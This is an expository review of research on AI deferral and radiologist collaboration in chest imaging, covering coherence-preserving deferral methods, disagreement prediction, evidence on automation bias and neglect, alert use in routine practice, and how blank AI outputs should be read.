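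Projection guarantees a coherent output, but not necessarily the one with the fewest errors. Multiplying the shares penalizes a single very low share more than counting expected errors does, so the two criteria can select different outputs. In this example they select the same one. If training had worked perfectly, the shares would imply about 48 errors per 100 such films for the projected output and 54 for deferring both opacity and consolidation.

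### A table of permitted transitions

Taxonomic Belief Propagation (TBP) works from the top of the tree down. For each finding, a table gives the chance of each action once the system has chosen an action for the parent. With the shares above, the table for consolidation is:

| Action on opacity | Consolidation absent | Consolidation present | Consolidation deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 100% | 0% | 0% |
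| Present | 15% | 48% | 37% |
| Deferred | 29% | 0% | 71% |

The zeros mark the incoherent pairs. The table shows the network's own shares if the system asserts opacity, and the two remaining shares scaled up to total 100% if it defers opacity.

The system combines this table with the shares for opacity to get the overall chance of each action on consolidation. The chance of asserting it is 0.42 × 0.48, or 20%. The chance of deferring it is 0.42 × 0.37 + 0.48 × 0.71, or 50%, which leaves 30% for excluding it.

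TBP and projection can therefore repair the same shares differently. The most likely complete output under TBP defers opacity and consolidation and excludes edema, which is the repair with 54 expected errors. This happens because ordinary training produces shares for consolidation whatever happens to opacity, but the table uses them as if they applied only after the system has asserted opacity. The network needs further training to adapt to this use.

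### Training through the table

Recursive Policy Optimisation (RPO) provides that training in two stages. The network first learns each finding separately, for up to 100 passes through the training films. In the second stage, also up to 100 passes, the loss uses the overall chances from the table. Despite its name, RPO is ordinary supervised training on labeled films, not reinforcement learning.

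When a film shows a consolidation, training rewards a higher chance of asserting it. That chance is the share for "opacity present" multiplied by the share for "consolidation present," so training can increase it by raising either share. Training therefore penalizes deferring on opacity, because doing so prevents the system from asserting a consolidation further down the tree that it may be good at recognizing.

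TBP assigns zero probability to incoherent outputs, but the fast decoder that Strong and colleagues use in their main tests can still produce one because it picks the action with the highest overall chance for each finding separately. Suppose the chances for opacity are 40% absent, 30% present and 30% deferred, and the network's shares for infiltration are 5% absent, 5% present and 90% deferred. The overall chance of deferring infiltration is then 55%. The fast decoder therefore excludes opacity but defers infiltration, which is a deductive defect. An exact decoder avoids this by choosing the whole output at once.

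### How the tests worked

The tests compared independent decisions, the same network with longer ordinary training, projection, and RPO with the fast decoder. The longer training matched the length of RPO's second stage, to check whether RPO helps only because of the extra training time.

Three radiologists labeled each film in VinDr-CXR. Strong and colleagues treated one as the reader who receives deferred findings and used the other two as the reference, then repeated this for each of the three. Each radiologist's dataset contained between 6,125 and 6,582 studies. The CheXpert subset has 500 studies, each labeled by five readers. Four of them took turns as the reader, with the remaining readers as the reference. A tie counted as "present," so a finding on VinDr-CXR was present if either reference radiologist had marked it. These tests therefore scored answers by agreement with other radiologists,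 not with a CT scan or a later diagnosis.

The tests on the other two datasets used simulated readers. PadChest provided 6,320 radiographs with 61 findings, and a program imitated the physician. ADPv2 contains microscope images of colon tissue, so it tested the method outside radiography.

The researchers then varied the deferral budget, the share of all decisions that go to the reader, from 0% to 100% in about 100 steps. At each step, the system deferred the decisions where "defer" had the largest lead and had to assert or exclude the rest. The researchers used the reader's stored labels for the deferred findings. The table shows averages over all budgets. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, pooled over all findings.

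| Dataset | Measure | Independent decisions | Longer training | Projection | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | Incoherence | 10.7% | 13.8% | 0% | 0.4% |
| | Balanced accuracy | 85.2% | 84.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| CheXpert | Incoherence | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% | about 0% |
| | Balanced accuracy | 81.1% | 82.3% | 81.2% | 84.1% |
| PadChest | Incoherence | 12.4% | 13.1% | 0% | about 0% |
| | Balanced accuracy | 67.9% | 67.1% | 69.2% | 72.1% |
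| ADPv2 | Incoherence | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0% | 0.9% |
| | Balanced accuracy | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 90.0% |

### Reading the incoherence figures

The 10.7% for VinDr-CXR is the share of incoherent groups, not the share of films with a faulty output. A group is one parent finding with its immediate children on one film, and it counts as incoherent if anything in it breaks a rule. The VinDr-CXR tree has about 13 parents, so 10.7% corresponds to roughly 1.4 incoherent groups per film. Counting each parent-child pair separately gives 5.4%.

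Averaging over budgets also hides how widely the incoherence rate varies. When the system defers nothing, the only possible fault is a taxonomic contradiction, which almost never occurred, and when it defers everything, no fault is possible. In the full curve that Strong and colleagues show for one VinDr-CXR radiologist, incoherence peaks when the system defers about 60% of decisions. A hospital would choose one budget, and its incoherence rate could be well above or below the average.

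The more common fault differed between the two datasets with real radiologists. On VinDr-CXR, most faults were deductive defects (8.8%, compared with 1.9% for delegation violations). These are redundant deferrals, which a hospital could use as a second look. On CheXpert, delegation violations (3.8%) were more common than deductive defects (1.1%).

### What coherence cost in accuracy

Projection barely changed balanced accuracy on three of the four datasets and raised it by 1.3 points on PadChest. But it relies on the network's shares being comparable between findings. In another test with one VinDr-CXR radiologist, Strong and colleagues trained the network with a focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult examples. Projecting that network's output cut balanced accuracy from 86.0% to 72.2%. A hospital adding projection to an existing product would have to check for such a drop.

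Before projection, the focal-loss network had the highest balanced accuracy of any version in that test, and only 0.6% of its parent-child pairs were incoherent, compared with 5.8% for the usual loss. Switching to another ordinary loss therefore removed most of the incoherence without any rules about handoffs. However, longer training of the same kind raised the rate to 8.9%.

RPO's clearest gain with real radiologists was on CheXpert, where balanced accuracy rose by 3.0 points. Longer training alone gave 1.2 of those points. On VinDr-CXR, RPO raised the pooled F1 score from 0.749 to 0.768, but its balanced accuracy was not significantly better than that of independent decisions. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct. The significance tests treat repeated runs on the same films as separate evidence and do not adjust for the number of comparisons, so small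 differences deserve little weight.

The exact decoder for TBP removes the remaining incoherence, but its effect on accuracy varied between the two datasets. On VinDr-CXR, its pooled F1 was 0.781, slightly higher than the fast decoder's. On CheXpert, its pooled F1 was 0.698, lower than both the fast decoder's (0.764) and that of independent decisions (0.734).

Strong and colleagues recommend the fast decoder where speed matters. It takes 0.2 milliseconds per VinDr-CXR film, compared with 1.2 milliseconds for the exact decoder and 242 for projection. Projection is slow because it solves the tree again for every finding and action to rank the deferrals. Even projection's quarter of a second hardly matters to a radiologist who spends many seconds on each film, so the choice in clinical use should depend on accuracy and on whether the hospital needs a guarantee.

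The strict contract, strong subtree handoff, gave similar results. With RPO, balanced accuracy was 85.5% on VinDr-CXR and 83.7% on CheXpert, and incoherence was below 0.1% on both. The CheXpert runs used a different rule for when to stop training, so they are not directly comparable with the main results. On VinDr-CXR, the baseline of independent decisions has the same 10.7% incoherence as under Selective-Exclusion. This is puzzling because the strict contract also forbids excluding a subtype of a deferred finding, which should be common since most subtypes are absent on most films. The researchers may have scored the baseline under Selective-Exclusion instead.

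### What stored labels leave out

The radiologists in these datasets labeled whole films before the deferral system existed. If the system defers infiltration, the test uses the radiologist's existing label as the answer, regardless of the rest of the output. Two handoffs that defer the same findings therefore get the same answers, even if one would confuse a real reader. The tests cannot show whether coherent handoffs lead to fewer missed findings than incoherent ones. Strong and colleagues plan a prospective hospital study.

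Sun and colleagues came a little closer by using readings that radiologists had made with AI assistance, but no radiologist received their router's deferrals either. Research on outlining organs and lesions has the same gap. In *DeferredSeg*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a system that defers individual pixels. One term in its training loss favors sending neighboring pixels to the same party, so that the expert would correct connected regions rather than scattered dots. They tested the system with simulated experts and with outlines that clinicians had drawn earlier.

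A reader study could measure the effect directly. Radiologists would read films that have a reference standard from CT or follow-up, under three conditions in random order: without AI, with independent decisions, and with the projected version of the same output. The model and the deferral budget would stay fixed, and readings of the same film would be several weeks apart. The study should include many films on which the two outputs differ, since films with identical outputs can't be used to measure the effect of coherence.

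The main outcome would be missed findings, with separate counts for those the model deferred and those it wrongly excluded. The researchers should also record false alarms, reading time and whether the radiologist answered every deferred question. Projection changes both who decides some findings and how clear the handoff is. To help separate these effects, a fourth condition would show the independent output with its contradictions highlighted but its deferrals unchanged.

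Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose radiologists miss 20% of deferred findings with independent decisions and 15% with projection. To detect that difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each condition would need about 900 deferred findings that are really present, if every reading is independent. The required number would probably be higher because several radiologists would read the same films.

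### Predicting disagreement

Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023), in *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, propose a different remedy. A second model predicts whether the radiologist will disagree with the first model about a finding, and the screen changes accordingly. Each finding goes into one of four categories:

- **Review Required:** a serious finding with predicted disagreement. The radiologist has to answer yes or no before submitting the report.
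- **Quick Access:** a less serious finding with predicted disagreement. The radiologist sees it and can add it to the report.
- **Automatic Inclusion:** a finding that the model detects, with predicted agreement. It goes into the report unless the radiologist removes it.
- **Searchable:** a finding that the model considers absent, with predicted agreement. It appears only if the radiologist searches for it.

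Review Required works like a deferral that the radiologist must acknowledge. For example, the radiologist has to answer a question about pneumothorax without seeing the model's answer. Searchable findings are not mentioned, so the radiologist has to know that the model checked for them. The sorting treats each finding separately, so it could leave lung opacity to the radiologist while adding consolidation to the report automatically. It would still need something like projection to be coherent.

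The data came from DrAid, a chest radiograph product in use at a hospital in Nam Dinh, Vietnam. Sanchez and colleagues state that the model and the final report disagreed on an average of 6.5% of findings across 9,775 patients. That figure may be an error, because the disagreement rates they list for individual findings average 5.3%, and 6.5% is the average prevalence in the same list. The list also shows how far everyday reporting can depart from a findings tree, with consolidation appearing in 1.73% of patients and lung opacity in 0.00%.

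One radiologist read over 99% of the films and could see the model's output while writing the report. If that radiologist accepted a wrong output, the case counts as agreement. A disagreement model trained on these data would predict when this radiologist overrules the software, which is different from predicting when the software is wrong.

*CheXthought* (2026) reports a much higher disagreement rate, 32.3%, between radiologists and three general or medical AI models on 604 chest radiographs. Radiologists disagreed with one another almost as often (31.8%, on a different set of films). The same project trained a model to predict disagreement from the image, and its predicted rates were close to the observed ones. That is encouraging, but a screen like the one Sanchez and colleagues propose must predict which finding on which film will cause disagreement, and a model can match the average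 rate without being able to do that.

Sanchez and colleagues estimate from a simulation that their design would reduce the radiologist's workload by 4.8% compared with simply listing everything the model detects. They assumed a disagreement model that detects 80% of disagreements and raises a false alarm on 3% of agreements, but did not train one. They also chose values for the effort of each click, search and look at the image rather than measuring them.

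The false-alarm rate matters most because agreement is so common. At 5.3% disagreement, 1,000 decisions include 53 disagreements and 947 agreements. The assumed model would catch about 42 of the disagreements and raise about 28 false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it would raise about 95, and the workload in the simulation rises by 12% instead of falling.

Workload is also a poor measure for choosing between disagreement models. In the simulation, workload rises from 92.2% to 96.5% of the baseline when the model detects 95% of disagreements instead of 30%, so a model that misses most disagreements looks more efficient. Each missed disagreement either puts a finding in the report that the radiologist would have rejected or hides one that the radiologist would have added. Sanchez and colleagues did not measure how often radiologists would catch these errors. They planned a separate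 user study to test the workload estimates and the safety features.

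## How readers respond to AI output

The tests of deferral methods reuse answers that radiologists gave before the systems existed, so they do not show how radiologists behave once they see a model's answer. Evidence on that behavior comes from reader experiments and hospital logs. Researchers look mainly for two errors in how readers rely on AI. Automation bias is following a system's output against evidence the reader could have used, and automation neglect is giving the output less weight than its accuracy warrants.

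Appropriate reliance means giving the output the weight it deserves in each case, which does not guarantee a correct answer. If a model is right on 95% of similar films and the reader has no other useful evidence, following it is reasonable, even when it turns out to be wrong.

### Why average accuracy can hide both errors

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 films, first alone and later with a model that is right on 80 of them. The table shows the number of correct answers the radiologist gives.

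| | Model right (80 films) | Model wrong (20 films) | All 100 films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Radiologist with the model | 72 | 8 | 80 |

With the model's output, the radiologist corrected 8 mistakes but changed 8 correct answers to wrong ones, so researchers who reported only the last column would conclude that the model made no difference. If the films contained enough evidence to justify those 8 correct answers, changing them was automation bias. The radiologist also stayed wrong on 8 films where the model was right, which may be automation neglect. To detect either error, researchers have to separate correct outputs from incorrect ones, or compare each reader's answers on the same film with and without the output.

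### What radiologists do with a probability

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026; first reported in a 2023 working paper) compared how 227 radiologists assessed chest radiographs with and without a model's predictions. Most of the radiologists worked for teleradiology companies, and the radiographs came from a pool of 324 Stanford patients. The radiologists saw the film alone, with the clinical history, with the model's probabilities, or with both, and used a slider to give their own probability for each finding. The model was a CheXpert classifier from 2019 that uses only the image.

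One group of 159 radiologists saw each patient once. Another 33 read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same film. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the model and then again with it. Five chest specialists supplied the reference standard, so "accuracy" here means agreement with expert opinion. The main analysis covered airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

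Seeing the model's probabilities did not significantly improve the radiologists' average accuracy, even though they had a lot to gain from the model. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a film with the finding higher than one without it, was 0.85, which was better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of model and radiologist reached 0.88. When the radiologists saw the model's probabilities, their estimates moved 18.3% closer to the model's and reading took 4% longer. But seeing the clinical history brought their estimates 4.0% closer to the reference standard.

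The flat average included both gains and losses. The output helped radiologists when the model gave a finding a very low probability and hindered them when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hindered those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a formula for how a reader updates an opinion:

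log odds with AI = *b* × log(strength of the AI evidence) + *d* × log odds without AI

Here, *b* is the weight a reader gives to the model's evidence, and *d* is the weight given to the reader's own odds that the finding is present. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The strength of the model's evidence is how many times likelier its output is when the finding is present than when it is absent. A reader who combines the evidence correctly has *b* = *d* = 1. Automation bias means that *b* is larger than *d*, and automation neglect means that *b* is smaller. In the version that best fitted the data, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, which is consistent with automation neglect.

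Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an opacity at 20%, and the model's output is six times as likely with an opacity as without one. If the two assessments rest on separate evidence, the odds should rise from 1:4 to 6:4, a probability of 60%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist reaches only 32%.

The harm comes from what Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. Radiologists treat the model's output as independent evidence, even though they and the model look at the same image and their opinions overlap. Underweighting the output cannot explain the harm, because a reader who only underweights good evidence still adjusts their assessment in the right direction.

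Suppose 10% of patients have an opacity, a radiologist sees a faint haze and estimates 40%, and the model gives 30%. Compared with the usual 10%, the model's figure looks like evidence for an opacity, and with the estimated weights the radiologist raises the estimate to 50%. But if the model usually scores such hazes much higher when the opacity is real, 30% is a low score for this film, and the radiologist should have lowered the estimate. In the data, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the model's probability was between 20% and 60%, although correct updating would have lowered them.

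The researchers then used this theory to sort the readings into groups:

| Predicted effect of the output | Share of readings | Observed change in distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 25.1% | 9.5 points closer |
| Could help or harm | 52.4% | 3.2 points further away |
| Harms | 22.5% | 4.2 points further away |

Weighted by how common each group is, these changes almost cancel out, leaving the readings about 0.2 points worse.

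Two other papers support parts of this account. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that an informative AI signal can make decisions worse when people ignore its overlap with what they already know. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a new experiment on AI recommendations, reanalyzes the radiologists' data, and finds signs of automation neglect in both. Only the new experiment is independent confirmation, and it is less informative about radiologists.

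### The case for giving a film to one party

Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether the model, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the model's output should decide a case, given the probability the model reports. They assumed that radiologist time costs $10 per patient and varied the cost of a missed finding. For airspace opacity, the model should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide up to 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the model's output.

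The reason is that assisted radiologists are seldom the best option. When the model is confident that there is no opacity, seeing the output improves a radiologist's estimate, but the model alone is better still. When the model is unsure, radiologists do better without it. If they combined the information correctly, assistance would be the best choice for many more cases. (The routers that Sun and colleagues trained on Collab-CXR, the public dataset from this experiment, gave guided readers a much larger role.)

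This is good evidence about one way of presenting one model. The radiologists had a short training session instead of months of practice, and they had no earlier films for comparison. The calculation treats each finding separately and assumes that radiologists would read the same way if they received only the cases the rule assigned to them.

Other evidence is more favorable to assistance. In the MASAI trial, radiologists who saw risk scores and marks found more cancers. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of reader studies in cancer imaging in which AI raised sensitivity from 0.67 to 0.79 and specificity from 0.82 to 0.87, although there were concerns about bias in half of those studies. The case for letting either the AI or the radiologist decide alone therefore seems weaker for assistance in general than for outputs like the one Agarwal and colleagues tested, which was only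 a probability and often an intermediate one. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the case applies to generative AI.

### Who benefits

The effect of AI assistance varies widely among radiologists. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analyzed 140 radiologists from the same project across 15 findings. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of AI ranged from increasing a radiologist's error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4 points, while unaided errors ran from about 6 to 14 points. For judging whether a film was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from an increase of 8.9 points to a reduction of 5.6 points.

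Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict, alone or together, how AI assistance would affect a radiologist's performance. Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more than stronger ones.

A radiologist who happens to do badly on some films will probably do better on the same films next time, with or without AI. When Yu and colleagues used the same films to measure both unaided skill and the benefit of AI, each extra point of unaided error seemed to bring 0.36 points of benefit. When they used separate films, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Any study that selects weak readers by their scores and then measures their improvement on the same cases could overstate the benefit of AI for the same reason.

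Studies that group readers by seniority avoid that problem, but their results conflict. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues found the clearest gains among less experienced readers. An earlier review, *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, found some studies in which novices gained most and others in which experienced physicians did. In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, 111 radiologists read 50 films without AI and then 50 others with it. Average scores, which started just under 600, rose by 20 points for junior radiologists, 25 for intermediate ones and 17 for senior ones. Total reading time fell from 3,279 to 1,926 seconds. But the radiologists always read the AI films second, so practice or easier films could account for part of both the higher scores and the shorter reading time.

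In Yu and colleagues' data, radiologists benefited less from AI the further the model's probability was from the reference, both for all findings combined and for half of the individual findings. Agarwal and colleagues mention a 2026 reanalysis by Daniel Martin, in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from AI.

### When the suggestion is wrong

Real models often make errors on films that are hard for everyone, so it is difficult to tell whether the output misled the reader. Some researchers therefore plant wrong answers. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with a suggested BI-RADS category (the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image is) that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion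 was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

| | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, but even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The drop overstates the harm because it is measured against cases where a correct suggestion may have helped. Radiologists' unaided accuracy on the same mammograms would probably fall between the two columns.

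Average accuracy can also hide the effect of rare system errors. Across the 40 cases, inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time and very experienced ones about 71%. If the system were wrong in 5% of cases and the radiologists responded the same way, the averages would be 77% and 80%. The inexperienced group would look almost as safe as the very experienced group, although a wrong suggestion would still mislead them just as often.

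Dratsch's result looks like strong automation bias, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found automation neglect. Differences between the tasks may explain this. A BI-RADS category is a finished answer that a reader can accept, and neighboring categories can be hard to tell apart. A radiologist given a probability of 35% still has to form an opinion. The studies also measure different things, and a reader can underweight AI output on average but still follow it on the films where it is wrong.

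Whether advice is labeled "AI" may matter less than whether it is accurate. In an experiment by Susanne Gaube and others, people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, inaccurate advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried.

How the system displays and stores its output may also affect how often readers follow it. In a 2023 pilot study by Bernstein and colleagues, six radiologists read 90 chest radiographs for possible lung cancer, first without AI and then with simulated AI results, some of them deliberately wrong. Wrong results increased both missed cancers and false alarms. The radiologists raised fewer false alarms when they believed that the AI result would not stay in the patient's file, perhaps because they felt freer to disagree with it. They missed fewer cancers when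 a box marked the region the AI flagged as suspicious. Six readers are too few to settle either point, but a larger study could easily test both features.

### Alerts for blood clots in routine practice

Experiments cannot show how behavior changes over years of use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed the introduction of an FDA-cleared system for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung arteries, at eight sites of one health system between 2019 and 2022. Its data cover 117,063 CT scans and 389 radiologists, including the years before the system was introduced.

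When the system detected a clot, it moved the scan up the queue and displayed an orange alert with a preview image and a heat map. Otherwise it showed a grey indicator. The logs recorded the system's prediction, the times at which the radiologist opened the scan, started drafting the report and signed it, and whether they moved the cursor over the preview. The researchers used language-processing software to extract the radiologist's diagnosis from the report.

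The median radiologist hovered over the preview for 32% of alerts. Another analysis in the same paper gives lower rates, so the two may count alerts differently. Hovering is only a rough measure of attention, since a radiologist can notice an orange alert without hovering over it. For the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, so if the timestamps are right, the system worked as a second opinion during the reading and did little to reorder the queue.

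Radiologists agreed with 84% of the system's positive outputs and 97% of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative outputs more readily, but much of this gap could arise because clots are rare. In 1,000 scans, the system reported a clot in about 106 and no clot in about 894. Radiologists disagreed with about 17 of the positive outputs and 16 of the negative ones, so a similar number of disagreements made up a much larger share of the positive outputs.

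In one study, radiologists rejected about 30% of positive AI outputs in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly stabilized. They may have learned that these outputs were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. Improvements to the interface and fear of liability could also have contributed. The study has no independent reference standard, so it cannot distinguish these explanations.

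If tired radiologists accept positive AI outputs more readily, they should reject fewer of them at night. Radiologists rejected 18.5% of positive outputs on day shifts, 16.3% in the evening and 15.4% at night. This pattern fits the hypothesis, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Rejection rates also differed little between weekends (17.0%) and weekdays (16.1%). Shift is a crude measure of fatigue, because a radiologist may start the night well rested.

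Individual habits varied more. Five years after the system arrived, some radiologists still rejected about half of its positive outputs, while others accepted nearly all of them. Agreement was highest, at 91%, among radiologists who hovered the cursor over about a quarter of alerts. It was about 81% among both those who rarely hovered and those who hovered most. The researchers suggest that radiologists who rarely hover ignore the alerts, while those who hover most examine them critically. This is plausible but speculative, because the data show only where the cursor went.

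Repeat scans within 30 days are a weak check on whether the AI or the radiologist was right, because only 3.8% of patients had one. When the radiologist had rejected an AI alert on the first scan, neither detected a clot on 65.4% of repeat scans, and both detected one on 30.8%. These percentages imply a group of only about 26 patients. The radiologist may have missed a clot in some of the eight patients with a later clot, but new clots could also have formed. When only the radiologist had reported a clot on the first scan, neither detected one on 54.2% of repeat scans, which could mean that the first report was a false alarm or that treatment had worked.

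### Before, during or after the reading

A system can show its output before the reader opens the image, along with the image, or after the reader has reached a conclusion. Reading the image before seeing the output is the most obvious protection against automation bias, because the reader then has an independent opinion to compare with the output. It also leaves a record of that opinion, which may matter to jurors in a lawsuit.

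Readers who rate a case before seeing the AI output may defend their first answer. *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018) tested this with three radiologists and 500 breast ultrasound cases. The radiologists first rated each case alone, then saw the system's score and could revise their rating. At least four weeks later, they rated 450 of the cases with the score visible from the start. The table gives the AUC for each radiologist.

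| | Alone | Score after own rating | Score from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| Radiologist 2 | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.831 |
| Radiologist 3 | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.799 |

The average gain was about twice as large when the score was visible from the start (0.067, compared with 0.033), and only those gains were statistically significant. All three radiologists still did worse than the system alone, which reached 0.865, so they underused it in both arrangements. But the condition with the score visible from the start always came last, so familiarity with the task or the cases may have helped. Some of the researchers worked for Koios Medical, a company that develops this kind of software.

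Seeing the score from the start made the radiologists' ratings more alike. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between pairs of radiologists rose from 0.42–0.55 to 0.62–0.75. That was higher than each radiologist's agreement with their own unaided ratings a month apart, which was 0.53–0.60. This consistency is welcome when the system is right, but it also means that readers are more likely to make the same mistake when the system is wrong. Double reading then loses some of its value as an independent check.

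Barinov and colleagues note that earlier studies of detection software found little difference between the two orders. They suggest this is because a late mark in a detection task points to a place the reader may have overlooked, which the reader can check without admitting an error of judgment. A late score in a diagnostic task contradicts a conclusion the reader has already reached about a lesion.

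Germany's PRAIM study fits this explanation. Radiologists changed their assessment 48% of the time when the safety net marked a region on a mammogram they had just cleared, so having already reached a conclusion did not stop them from revising it. MASAI showed the risk score throughout and made the marks available at the end. Neither study compared early marks with late ones, so they show that late marks can work but not that they work better.

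The order probably matters less for the errors that Agarwal and colleagues describe. The 35 radiologists who read first still had to combine their opinion with the AI's overlapping one, and reading first does not reveal how much the two overlap. The published estimates of *b* and *d* pool these radiologists with the 33 who read each film under all four conditions, so the estimates cannot show whether reading first made either error smaller. Reading first also prevents the software from saving time on the initial reading, which is one of the main reasons hospitals buy it.

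### Showing readers how often the system is wrong

Another proposed remedy is to tell readers how accurate the system is. This may work, since *Learning from an Unknown DGP* suggests that people give AI more weight when they believe it is more accurate. A reader who neglects a good system might therefore use it more after seeing its record.

But the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study already had such information. Before the experiment, they saw the model's performance on various findings, a comparison with radiologists, and 50 example films with its output, and they had to answer comprehension questions correctly. Only 16% later said the model was inaccurate. Still, they gave the model's evidence about 30% of the weight they gave their own judgment. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort is probably not the main cause.

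More trust could make some readings worse. In the earlier example, the radiologist moved from 40% to 50%, although the model's output should have lowered the estimate. A radiologist who gave full weight to both opinions but still ignored the overlap between them would have moved to 72%. Accuracy figures can correct neglect of the model's output, but readers also need to know what the output adds to what they can already see on the film.

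Telling readers about a model's errors can also make them trust it too little. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research in which people penalized machine experts more heavily than human ones for the same error rate. A reader deciding whether to trust "no effusion" on a ward film needs to know how often that output is wrong on that ward, which an overall error rate doesn't show. Feedback on the reader's own accuracy for each type of finding might be equally valuable if Martin's result holds up, but none of these studies tested it as a remedy.

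### Showing output only where it helps

If output in the middle of the probability range does harm, the software could show output only when the model is confident. Agarwal and colleagues' results support this, since radiologists did better with the output when the model gave a low probability and worse when it was unsure. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) cite research in which users relied on AI more appropriately when the system varied whether and when it showed the AI's help, though they often found the task more complex and demanding.

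The potential gain from selective display may be smaller than it first appears. On the films where the output helps most, the model alone did better than the assisted radiologist, so a department interested only in accuracy and cost would automate those readings. Selective display makes more sense where the law or hospital policy requires a radiologist to read every film, because hiding uncertain output avoids some harm.

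Tailoring the display to each radiologist would be difficult. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, 48% of radiologists improved with AI on the main findings, and Yu and colleagues could not predict which ones from their experience or skill. A hospital would have to test each radiologist on many films with and without the output, then confirm the result on separate films to avoid mistaking luck for benefit. It would also have to repeat the test after software updates.

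Readers may also interpret missing output differently when only some of it is hidden. In the experiment, radiologists either saw all the model's probabilities or knew they would see none. Under selective display, an attentive reader might infer from a blank next to "lung opacity" that the model was unsure, while another might think the model had found nothing.

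## Findings the output does not mention, and draft reports

Hiding uncertain output would leave more findings unmentioned, but findings often go unmentioned even when no output is hidden. This can happen for at least five reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Why the output is silent | What the model found out | What the reader should do |
|---|---|---|
| The finding seems absent | Its score was very low | Treat the silence as an exclusion, if the model has a good record |
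| The score fell just short of the threshold | There was some sign of the finding | Look again |
| The finding is outside the scope | Nothing | Read as if there were no model |
| The image was unsuitable, or the software failed | Nothing | Read without the model, or repeat the image |
| The model left the finding to the reader | Too little to be worth asserting | Decide |

The first two reasons for a blank screen differ only in degree. With a threshold of 50%, scores of 3% and 47% both leave the screen blank, although many radiologists would look at the image again if they saw the 47%. An unsuitable image or a software failure is the easiest reason to handle with a fixed rule. The MASAI trial, for example, sent unscored mammograms to double reading.

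### What one blank covers

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that drafts a report for every plain radiograph. A flagging system at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals around Chicago, uses the drafts to find patients with an unexpected pneumothorax that needs urgent attention. Its developers designed it to ignore small, harmless pneumothoraces and patients who have recently had chest surgery, in whom some air is expected.

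In 2024 the system screened 97,651 radiographs, without showing its flags to clinicians, and flagged 78. According to the radiologists' final reports, 33 radiographs showed a pneumothorax of the kind it screened for and led to a call to the clinical team. The system had flagged 24 of these (72.7%). The other 9 were among the 97,573 radiographs it left unflagged, or about 1 in 11,000. The absence of a flag was therefore a very reliable sign that the patient did not have this kind of pneumothorax, mainly because so few patients had one.

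A blank output does not rule out anything else. The patient could still have a small or postoperative pneumothorax, a broken rib or pneumonia. If the model produced no draft, the system never screened the image at all. A clinician who knew only that "the AI checks for pneumothorax" would misunderstand most of these cases.

In 8 of the 9 missed cases, the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. That wording could mean either that the model detected no air or that it detected a little and classified it as unimportant.

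### Software that has to interpret a blank

Hospitals may use software to check the sentences of a report against a model's list of findings. Like radiologists, this software has to handle findings that are missing from the list. If the report says "no pleural effusion" and the list has no entry for effusion, the software has to accept or reject the sentence.

In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) had a model fill in a checklist of 12 findings from each chest radiograph. The model was told to cover all 12, but before any training it left out at least one on 59% of the checklists. They then tested eight language models as checkers. Each checker saw a checklist and one sentence from a report, but not the image, and decided whether the checklist supported the sentence.

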